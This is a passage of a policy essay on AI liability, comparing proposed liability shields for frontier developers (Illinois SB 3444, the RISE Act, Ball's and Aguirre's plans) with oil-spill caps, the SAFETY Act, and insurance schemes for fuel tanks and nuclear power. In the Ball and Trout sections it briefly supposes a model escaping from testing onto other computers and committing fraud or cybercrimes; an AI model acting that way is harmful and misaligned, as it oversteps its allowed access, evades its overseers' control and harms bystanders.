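Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot depends on who provides the information. The statute doesn't protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing that information. A developer can argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote, at a user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. A plaintiff can respond that the model composes new sentences. In 2008 an appeals court held that Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site, lost its protection where it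 had materially contributed to unlawful content by making users answer discriminatory questions. A chatbot contributes much more than that when it invents an accusation, but it is closer to a search engine when it accurately quotes a web page, so Section 230 could cover some sentences of a reply and not others.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect text written by AI, but the Court decided that case without interpreting the statute. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. Neither opinion binds a court. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Florida judge to dismiss the case, which suggests that its lawyers doubted that the defense would succeed.

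This uncertainty lowers the value of a new shield. Suppose a developer expects $500 million a year in liability and thinks there is a 20% chance that Section 230 would block all of it. A new shield would then be worth only $400 million a year to the developer. Congress could restore the full value by declaring that Section 230 does not cover AI, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023. It could instead make Section 230 protection depend on safeguards, but a developer that doubts it has that protection wouldn't spend much on safeguards to keep it.

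### Oil tankers that lose their cap

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 caps what a shipowner owes for a spill and removes the cap if the owner broke a safety rule. Congress passed it the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. For oil spills, the Act replaced an 1851 law that limited a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident. When the Torrey Canyon broke up off Cornwall in 1967, only a $50 lifeboat was left, and the owners claimed they owed no more than that under American law.

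Under the 1990 Act, owners are strictly liable for cleanup and other people's losses. The original cap for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of the ship's volume) or $10 million, whichever was greater, and the government has since raised both figures. The owner loses the cap if the owner, an employee or a contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. The owner also loses it by failing to report the spill or refusing to help clean it up.

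Suppose a spill from a tanker of 50,000 gross tons causes $200 million of damage. At the original rate, the owner owes $60 million if it followed the rules and the full $200 million if a breach caused the spill. Compliance is worth $140 million to an owner that can pay, but only if there is a large spill.

A breach removes the liability cap only if it caused the accident. In 2004 the tanker Athos I hit an abandoned anchor on the bed of the Delaware River and spilled 264,000 gallons of oil. Its owner kept the cap, which was about $45 million, and a federal fund financed mostly by a tax on oil companies reimbursed it for another $88 million in cleanup costs. The fund also lets victims of a capped spill recover their losses. The AI bills that offer shields have no comparable fund.

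Few spills have cost more than the owner's cap. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Maritime Transportation* (2007), counted 51 spills between 1990 and 2006 that cost more than $1 million each, and ten of them exceeded the cap. In the other 41, the owner would have paid the same whether or not it had broken a rule.

Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters after 1990, but the threat of losing the cap may have contributed little to the decline. The same Act required tankers to have double hulls by 2015. Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (2011) that a double hull reduces the average spill by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents. The Act also let states impose their own unlimited liability, so in many places an owner that obeyed every federal rule still couldn't rely on the cap.

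Even a valid cap may be hard to use after a disaster. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, the Oil Pollution Act capped damages from an offshore drilling rig at $75 million on top of cleanup costs. BP waived the cap within weeks under intense political pressure, and a judge later found the company grossly negligent. BP paid more than $60 billion in total. An AI developer that expects similar pressure will value a shield against catastrophes at less than the liability it formally removes.

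Copying this design for AI would require detailed safety rules that a developer could break. The Coast Guard had spent decades writing such rules for ships. A judge can far more easily check whether a ship carried the required equipment than whether a developer tested a model adequately.

### Certified anti-terrorism products

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, security companies feared that a single failure of a scanner or guard service in another attack could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers them two levels of liability protection, but they must apply to the Department of Homeland Security and be approved in advance.

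The lower level, designation, caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. It also rules out punitive damages and sends all claims to federal court. For the higher level, certification, the department checks that the product performs as intended, matches its specifications and is safe to use. Courts then presume that the seller has a complete defence, and victims can overcome that presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application.

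Protection usually lasts five to eight years. A seller that significantly changes its product has to get the change approved or lose the protection. That requirement suits a baggage scanner, but frontier models change too often for it. An AI version would need to define which changes require approval or certify the developer's procedures instead.

The department approved its first products in 2004. Applicants complained about how much information it required, and it simplified the process in 2006. It has since granted roughly a thousand approvals, including for stadium security and the National Football League's security guidelines. Companies will submit to a technical review to get the protection, and a government office can run such reviews for many kinds of product.

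No court has decided whether the shield would block lawsuits after a major attack. In 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people at a concert. MGM Resorts, which owned both the hotel and the venue, asked federal courts to rule that the SAFETY Act barred the victims' claims, because the firm guarding the concert had a certification. The Act applies to acts of terrorism, and the government had not declared the shooting to be one. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any judge decided the question.

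The Act's success in attracting applicants is weak evidence about safety. Congress wanted companies to sell more security products, and it judged that leaving these products unused was more dangerous than using them. By contrast, a legislature worried about frontier AI fears that developers will release too much too soon.

### What happens to safety when liability falls

Two economic studies measured how companies and their customers behaved after the law reduced a company's liability, and their results appear to conflict.

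A parent company normally isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts, but some American courts used to make parents pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution if they controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), giving parents in some parts of the country much stronger protection, which parents elsewhere already had. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared the two groups' plants and found that stronger protection increased toxic emissions by 5 to 9%. Output didn't rise, so the likely cause was lower spending on pollution control.

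The 5 to 9% increase occurred even though subsidiaries still had to pay for their own pollution and obey environmental rules. A complete shield for an industry with few rules could have a larger effect.

Since 1994, the General Aviation Revitalization Act has barred most lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane is 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less frequent after planes reached that age, the opposite of what would be expected if liability made products safer. Pilots and owners could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer, and their behaviour changed in ways that suggest they took more care.

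The two results are compatible because different people controlled the danger. A factory's neighbours can do very little about its emissions. The manufacturer of an 18-year-old plane finished designing it long ago, but the owner can still maintain it and the pilot can stay on the ground in bad weather.

AI harms include both kinds. If a terrorist uses a model to design a biological weapon, the victims can't protect themselves, and the developer's immunity won't make the terrorist more careful. Only the developer could have made the model refuse, so a shield would probably weaken safety, as it did with pollution. A doctor who relies on an AI tool for a diagnosis is more like a pilot, because the doctor can check the answer and may check more thoroughly if the developer can't share the blame. This evidence therefore supports the RISE Act, which would protect developers when professionals use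 their products, more than it supports a shield against liability for mass-casualty disasters. The support is limited because a manufacturer can't redesign an old plane, whereas the RISE Act would cover products that developers are still designing.

### The Illinois bill

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois legislature in February 2026. It would protect frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes if they published two documents.

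The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train or costs more than $100 million in computing power. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model counts as a developer.

The shield covers only "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm. The harm must come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone created or used, or from something the model did without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. A billion-dollar attack by a hacker using a model would fall outside the definition because a person directed it.

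The minimum size gives a developer in a borderline case a reason to prove that the harm was larger than the victims claimed. A developer whose model wrongly causes $900 million of damage could owe all of it, while one whose model causes $1.1 billion could owe nothing.

Developers lose the shield if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that was merely careless would stay protected.

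The first document, a safety and security protocol, must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses, what it might do when a model reaches one, and how it reduces the risks. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, monitoring after release, and how the developer decides that a new model needs more tests. The second document, a transparency report, summarises the test results for a particular model and what the developer did about them. Developers may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information without giving reasons.

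Like the RISE Act, the bill sets no minimum standard for safeguards. A developer could qualify by stating that its managers may hold a meeting whenever a model reaches a danger threshold. It has to follow its protocol before release but can keep the shield even if it stops monitoring the model afterwards. It can also skip both documents for a model that it doesn't expect to differ materially from one it has already evaluated.

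A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by accepting the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or by reaching an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have to give the agency access to models for research, support evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks, and let the government release information about models already on the market. Developers that choose the federal agreement would file a certificate with the state's attorney general. The bill forbids false statements in the certificate but doesn't specify a penalty.

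Under this route, Illinois would have given up its residents' claims in return for precautions that the largest developers were already taking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the EU's code in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving a federal institute access to their models under agreements from 2024. The bill also accepts compliance with another state's similar safety framework, and California already requires large developers to publish one.

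The shield was worth less to developers than the headlines suggested. It would change only Illinois law, and courts usually apply the law of the place most closely connected with an injury. The bill also would not affect claims under the EU's product liability rules. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, so if a disaster's victims were spread evenly across the country, the shield would remove about 4% of the liability. That would reduce its value in the earlier example from $500 million a year to $20 million. The entire Act would also stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

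OpenAI supported the bill. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that this appeared to be a change of strategy, because the company had until then mostly opposed bills that would increase its liability. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

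Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually makes companies engaged in highly dangerous activities pay regardless of their state of mind. She also expected intent to be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped legislators draft bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project thought the bill was unlikely to pass and said that 90% of people in an Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The project campaigns against such exemptions, and answers to a poll question like that can depend heavily on its wording.

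According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill was still in a Senate committee in early April, and the committee had until April 24 to act. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that in July Illinois enacted a different bill, which requires outside safety audits and which both companies endorsed.

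### Other proposals

Ball would shield developers from liability for harm caused by customers' misuse, but only after a private certifier had audited them. His main argument is that AI resembles electricity and the telephone network. Nobody can sue a phone company over a fraudster's calls, and Ball thinks making AI developers pay for every misuse would amount to charging them for the harms of civilisation in general. He also notes that only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine compensation scheme.

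The comparison with telephones has limits, because a phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear power, where operators are liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate.

Ball's shield is narrower than full immunity. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people, and the shield would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer law. Ball also considers limiting the shield to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. For larger incidents, either a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise, or the developer would have no protection. SB 3444, by contrast,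 protects developers only when the harm is very large.

When the government revokes a certifier's licence, every developer that the certifier approved loses its shield. Ball intends this to make developers avoid lax certifiers, since one company's disaster could end the protection of all the others. But with only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps two or three certifiers, a revocation could expose half the industry to liability at once, including companies that did nothing wrong. Officials might hesitate to do that, and a lax certifier's clients could count on it.

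California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass it that year. The federal RISE Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

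Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, would increase developers' liability before offering them a way to reduce it. His plan, set out in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, would make developers strictly liable for AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at the same time. Victims could collect full damages from any company that shared responsibility, and executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by making a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system lacked at least one of the three properties or was safe and controllable enough.

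Aguirre's plan creates new liability, so there is a protection to withhold from developers that don't meet the safety conditions. It also ties the incentive to the level of danger, since a company could qualify for the protection by building a narrow medical system instead of a general autonomous one. The judgment-proof problem still limits how much pressure the extra liability can put on developers. Aguirre would therefore also cap the computing power that AI models can use and let judges halt dangerous projects, and he thinks that preventing large-scale risks ultimately requires regulation.

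| Proposal | What developers would gain | What they would have to do | Who would judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | No liability for certain catastrophes | Publish a protocol and a report, or accept EU or federal arrangements | A court, after the harm |
| Ball's plan | No tort liability for customers' misuse | Pass a yearly audit | A licensed private certifier |
| SB 813, as introduced | A defence against injury and property claims | Have the model certified | A private body approved by the attorney general |
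| RISE Act | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product | Publish a model card and specification and keep them current | A court, after the harm |
| Aguirre's plan | A return from strict liability to fault-based liability | Prove that the system is weak, narrow, passive or controllable | A legal process for reviewing safety cases |

Anthropic rejects this kind of bargain. Anthropic (2026) argued in a June policy framework that complying with a federal safety law should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour under state law. It wants fines that grow with a company's revenue, and some way for the government to block or deter the release of dangerous models. In November its chief executive proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The principles, which do not include a liability shield,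 are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

Withholding a liability shield would affect even Anthropic, which opposes such shields in principle, because once a legislature had created one, Anthropic could use it as easily as OpenAI could. Anthropic's opposition makes it less likely that a legislature will create one.

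### Whether publication is too low a price

Critics of SB 3444 object that a company could obtain immunity just by writing two documents. The usual reply is that companies will take precautions if they know exactly what the law requires, but won't if a jury could decide years later that those precautions weren't enough.

Some evidence supports the reply. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. It promised to resume if Congress limited manufacturers' liability, and it did after Congress passed such a law in 1994. But this example shows that legal certainty can increase production, and frontier developers don't seem to need a shield to keep building models, since they have been growing extremely fast without one.

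Certainty has a less predictable effect on precautions. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Richard Craswell and John Calfee, 1986) analyses how companies behave when they can't tell how much care a court will demand. A company may take more care than the law requires, because each extra precaution makes it less likely to lose. It may also take less, if courts make so many mistakes that careless companies often escape liability. A precise rule removes both tendencies, so the company does what the rule requires and no more. Whether certainty produces adequate security therefore depends on whether the rule requires it or requires only a document.

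A shield with a cheap condition can therefore leave the public less safe than no shield at all. The developer with $131 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm has an expected liability of $1.31 billion a year. Without a shield, it would buy a $200 million safeguard that reduces the risk by a fifth, because that would save it $262 million in expected liability. If a nationwide version of SB 3444 removed the liability in return for $5 million of paperwork, the developer would publish the documents and drop the safeguard, which would no longer save it anything.

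The exclusion for reckless conduct limits this effect. If the developer thought a court was more than about 15% likely to call the missing safeguard reckless, it would still spend the $200 million to protect its $1.31 billion shield. A risk that high is plausible when the missing safeguard is a well-known precaution that every rival takes, but much less plausible when it is new and expensive, which is where the law could do most to change a developer's behaviour.

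Publication alone has some value. Outside researchers can criticise a weak protocol, and a developer that breaks its own published rules before release would lose the shield. But the risk of losing it also gives the developer a reason to promise as little as possible. Kierans and colleagues expect more from documentation, pointing out that strict documentation requirements for aviation software haven't stifled innovation. Regulators audit those documents, however, and can act against companies that don't comply, whereas nobody would check the Illinois documents until after a disaster.

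A demanding condition can offer just as much certainty if someone checks the safeguard before release, as the Department of Homeland Security does with security products. Congress could require the $200 million safeguard and several others in exchange for a dependable federal shield worth $1.31 billion a year. Illinois could not do this alone, because a developer that valued the state's shield at $20 million would decline it and risk being sued.

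## Refusing insurance

A developer without a liability shield can buy insurance against part of the risk. If insurers refused to cover developers that lacked safeguards, those developers would have to pay claims themselves. How they reacted would depend on how much money they had and whether anyone stopped them from operating uninsured.

### How insurers influence their customers

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can charge careful customers less, or make every customer pay the first part of a loss. It can require precautions, as cyber insurers do when they insist on two-factor authentication for a client's staff. It can send inspectors, and reject a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. Insurers sometimes also act together. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied the government to make airbags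 compulsory.

Insurance can also make customers less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance therefore makes an activity safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a company, but the company can keep operating unless someone else requires it to be insured. Almost every US state requires drivers to have insurance, mortgage lenders require it for houses, and most large oil ports require it for tankers.

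Trout reports that AI developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber policies, so a developer that lost these policies would lose customers. But these policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays on any one claim, so customers already buy from developers with almost no cover for a catastrophe. Lenders who finance data centres might want developers to have more cover, but they can't require it because nobody sells it.

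### When a state forbids cover

Insurers make commercial decisions, and a developer that one insurer turns down can try another. A state can forbid the coverage altogether. California and New York, for example, don't let companies insure against punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, because the punishment would lose its point if an insurer paid. Many other states allow this insurance, and some companies have bought it from insurers in Bermuda to get around the stricter states' rules.

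A legislature could similarly void any policy that covers harm from a frontier model whose developer lacks the required safeguards. But ordinary damages, unlike punitive damages, are supposed to compensate victims. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and a policy that pays the first $3 billion of any claim. If its model causes $5 billion of harm, the insurer pays $3 billion, the developer loses its $2 billion, and the victims recover everything. If the policy were void, the developer would still lose $2 billion, but the victims would recover $3 billion less. The ban would make the developer more careful only about smaller accidents, which the insurer would otherwise have paid for.

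A ban on insurance makes more sense where the insurance encourages people to cause the harm it covers. Kidnappers may expect a larger ransom from a victim with kidnap insurance, and Trout mentions anecdotal evidence that banning such insurance reduced kidnapping. Insurance against ransom demands for stolen model weights could create the same problem.

### The case for compulsory cover

In a December 2025 paper, Trout makes the most detailed argument for using insurers to regulate frontier developers. Trout begins with an idealised market in which companies understand their risks perfectly and courts make them pay for all the harm they cause. These companies would take the right amount of care, so insurers could not improve on it. In real markets, distortions lead companies to take too little care (or occasionally too much). Insurers could do more good where these distortions are worse.

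Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on preventing some disaster, but overconfidence and competition lead it to spend only $60 million. It then buys insurance, and moral hazard reduces its spending to $50 million. If the insurer's conditions and inspections raise that to $80 million, insurance has made the developer safer, though still not safe enough. If they raise it to only $55 million, the developer is less safe than it was without insurance.

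Trout expects insurers to do little good where the victims are the company's own customers. Customers avoid products that hurt them, so a company already has a commercial reason to make its products safe. Bystanders can't punish it this way. Companies also learn quickly from small, frequent accidents, but they can't learn from a disaster that has never happened. Insurers can therefore contribute most on rare catastrophes that harm bystanders. Trout's example is a model that escapes to other computers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

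Trout then considers which distortions affect frontier developers and whether insurers could correct them.

| Distortion | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|
| The developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause | Charge a premium that reflects the harm up to the policy's limit |
| Being first to market matters more than being safe | Set a minimum standard, since the insurer doesn't care which developer wins |
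| Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy it | Pay for research once and benefit from fewer claims across all its customers |
| One developer's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation | Give developers a way to police each other |
| Founders are overconfident and managers think about the next quarter | Turn a distant disaster into a bill that the developer pays this year |
| The government might rescue the industry after a disaster | Pay for some of the emergency response, though the effect is probably small |

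The yearly premium is particularly useful when liability would come years later, because a developer that gives little weight to a lawsuit in 2031 still has to pay for its insurance in 2027.

Insurers are less effective at preventing deliberate crimes, because attackers change their methods. They also struggle with injuries that appear decades later, as with asbestos, and with harm that no court can trace to a particular company. These weaknesses matter for AI because much of the concern about frontier models is that criminals will misuse them.

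Trout was surprised to find that limited assets were a minor problem for the largest developers. Trout tested whether developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 Google and Microsoft clearly could have, while smaller companies such as Mistral probably couldn't. Anthropic was a doubtful case then, but it could now pay several times that amount. However, the test has little bearing on the $1 trillion harm in the earlier examples, which no developer could pay for and no insurer would cover.

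Insurers also have to choose to work at preventing harm. They work harder when they have a few large customers rather than thousands of small ones, and when a single claim could be very expensive. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, seem to do best. The worst outcome is that an insurer finds it cheaper to win lawsuits than to prevent harm. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information after an attack. Under strict liability, clients would gain little by hiding evidence of carelessness.

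### Two kinds of mandate

Trout concludes that the government should make insurance compulsory but warns that a badly designed law would achieve almost nothing. If the law required many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover each and let insurers exclude catastrophes, insurers would compete for the business, charge too little and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves.

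Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion in coverage for specific catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure, and developers could not use insurance companies they owned.

Nobody sells such a policy today. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10% of the limit for a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects them to refuse anything much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it would make insurance companies offer the cover jointly.

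At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, the same as the safeguard in the earlier examples. If the insurer offered a 25% discount to developers that adopted the safeguard, the discount would save $50 million a year, so a developer that cared only about money would turn it down. If the insurer refused to sell the policy without the safeguard, the developer would have to adopt it or stop work. Most of the pressure would therefore come from the insurer's power to refuse, which it would have only because the law forbade developers to operate uninsured.

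An insurer might be reluctant to refuse cover. A mutual would belong to the frontier developers, which could set strict conditions to hold back a new rival or lenient ones to save themselves money. A pool the government set up to make cover available would find it awkward to turn a developer away. Trout doesn't want a lack of insurance to halt AI development, and calls that outcome "a pyrrhic victory". Developers would know this, and might reasonably expect some insurer to cover them in the end.

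### Fuel tanks in Michigan

A change in the rules for petrol stations offers a rare chance to measure what private insurers achieve. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Owners could buy at least $1 million of private insurance or join a state fund that offered similar cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, financed mainly by a petrol tax. Such funds typically charged owners about $100 per tank each year, regardless of the tank's age or condition.

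By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

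| State | Cover after July 1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998 and partly because many stations closed. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, which is 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that difference meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks. Each leak cost an average of $125,000 to clean up, so Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

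Private insurers charged according to risk. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997, another insurer refused to cover a typical station from 1975 with bare steel tanks and no corrosion protection. Yin and colleagues calculated that a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 on its first year's insurance by replacing them immediately, more than the roughly $2,700 it cost to do the work a year early. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. The rest came from closures, because the Michigan stations that closed had been unusually likely to leak.

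The state funds could have put pressure on owners too, since owners were supposed to meet federal technical standards to qualify for payment. William Foskett, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that states that could limit payments to owners who broke the rules did not necessarily do so. Owners and state legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left the ground polluted. An official deciding whether to withhold a protection from an AI developer after a disaster would face the same conflict, because the victims would need the money.

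The comparison has some weaknesses. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. The records for Illinois and Indiana also lacked the installation dates of more than half the tanks. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds. Every owner in all three states had to have some form of cover, so the study compares private insurance with state funds and doesn't show what happens when insurers refuse an owner who is allowed to keep operating without cover.

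*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) compares compulsory insurance with fines and direct rules. It found that small firms escaped fines by going bankrupt and ignored requirements to manage their risks. Insurance could work better because owners pay the premium in advance. That argument applies well to a small AI developer but poorly to one with $131 billion.

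Fuel tanks are also much easier to insure than frontier models. An insurer can look up a tank's age and material, and can learn from thousands of leaks a year which kinds of tanks fail. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and two models with the same published specifications may behave very differently.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI because there are few operators and disasters are rare. In the 1950s, American electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance, made them responsible for paying victims, and promised government money for larger losses. It also capped the total that victims could claim. Insurers pooled their money to provide this insurance through what is now American Nuclear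 Insurers.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Unlike a tanker owner, an operator keeps its liability cap even if it breaks a safety rule. Congress left safety mainly to the federal regulator that licenses reactors.

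American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings broadly agree with the regulator's. Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

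Private insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants only after the accident, when they realised that one company's carelessness could ruin them all. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to members of the institute. Operators had been liable for part of the cost of each other's accidents since the 1970s, but this had not led them to act, because they would pay only after an accident.

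Trout credits these arrangements with making American reactors much safer. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from insurance, because the government also tightened its rules after the accident and could close any plant that ignored them. The institute relied on that power too, and once forced out the managers of a badly run plant by leaking damaging information about them to the regulator. A mutual for AI developers would have no such regulator to rely on unless Congress created one.

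### What insurers now exclude

Insurers are withdrawing from AI, but for commercial reasons. Most American business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default, and insurers worry that they are taking on a risk they never priced. US lawsuits involving generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025.

Many American insurers use standard wording from Verisk, which introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest stops a general liability policy from covering injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise out of generative AI. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a business's products or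 finished work. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of employee benefit plans. It applies to almost any use or development of AI.

State regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI from coverage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. More than 60 insurers asked for exclusions in 2026. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and in July Verisk didn't know how many insurers had used one.

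The standard exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. If the shop's policy had the broadest exclusion, the shop would have to pay for its own defence and any damages. This would be true even if it had chosen a carefully tested model, because the exclusion depends on the type of technology, not the developer's safeguards. The exclusion therefore gives the shop a reason to avoid AI, but no reason to look for a safer model.

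Businesses could ask developers to promise to cover such losses. Some developers make this promise for copyright claims, but CSIS reports that their contracts also cap what they owe, which leaves the rest of the risk with the customer. So the exclusions put little pressure on developers unless customers buy less AI, and even then careful developers lose sales along with careless ones.

A few specialist insurers do look at safeguards. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before it will insure them. This is much closer to a safeguard condition, but such policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

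### Whether a rich developer needs insurance

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone cost five times as much.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus warns that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The warning is plausible, even though companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Trout estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital. A $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it, and insurers also need that capital to cover hurricanes, fires and car accidents.

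Anthropic has little financial need for the insurance it can get. A $300 million policy would equal about 0.2% of the $131 billion it had on hand. Even $20 billion of cover would raise the share of losses that victims of a $1 trillion disaster could recover only from about 13% to 15%. If insurers refused to cover Anthropic, it could pay for ordinary accidents itself but still couldn't pay for an extreme one.

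Self-insurance means paying for losses out of your own money. It is usually cheaper for a company that can afford it, because an insurer charges extra for its expenses, its profit and its uncertainty about the risk. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion claim, its expected loss is $20 million a year. A developer that could comfortably absorb a $2 billion loss would not pay $200 million a year to insure against it.

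Large companies often self-insure through a captive, an insurance company they own, which may cover nobody else. Alphabet and Microsoft both have one. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which sets money aside and pays claims. A captive can satisfy a law that requires insurance, and it can buy cover from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. It also lets the parent keep more information about its risks private. But the money stays within the group, and the captive's managers work for the company they are supposed to assess, so they are unlikely to refuse cover when a new model needs another month of testing.

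That is why Trout wants to bar captives. Under the rule, a developer that can already pay a $2 billion claim would have to hire an outside insurer, mainly so that the insurer would scrutinize it. A government could get the same scrutiny more directly by requiring the developer to pay for an outside audit, though an auditor wouldn't have to pay the $2 billion claim if it missed something.

Suppliers of computing power would compete with victims for a developer's cash, so a government could require any developer that self-insures to set aside money those suppliers can't claim. The fuel tank rules let large oil companies self-insure if they passed strict financial tests, but did not require them to set up such a fund.

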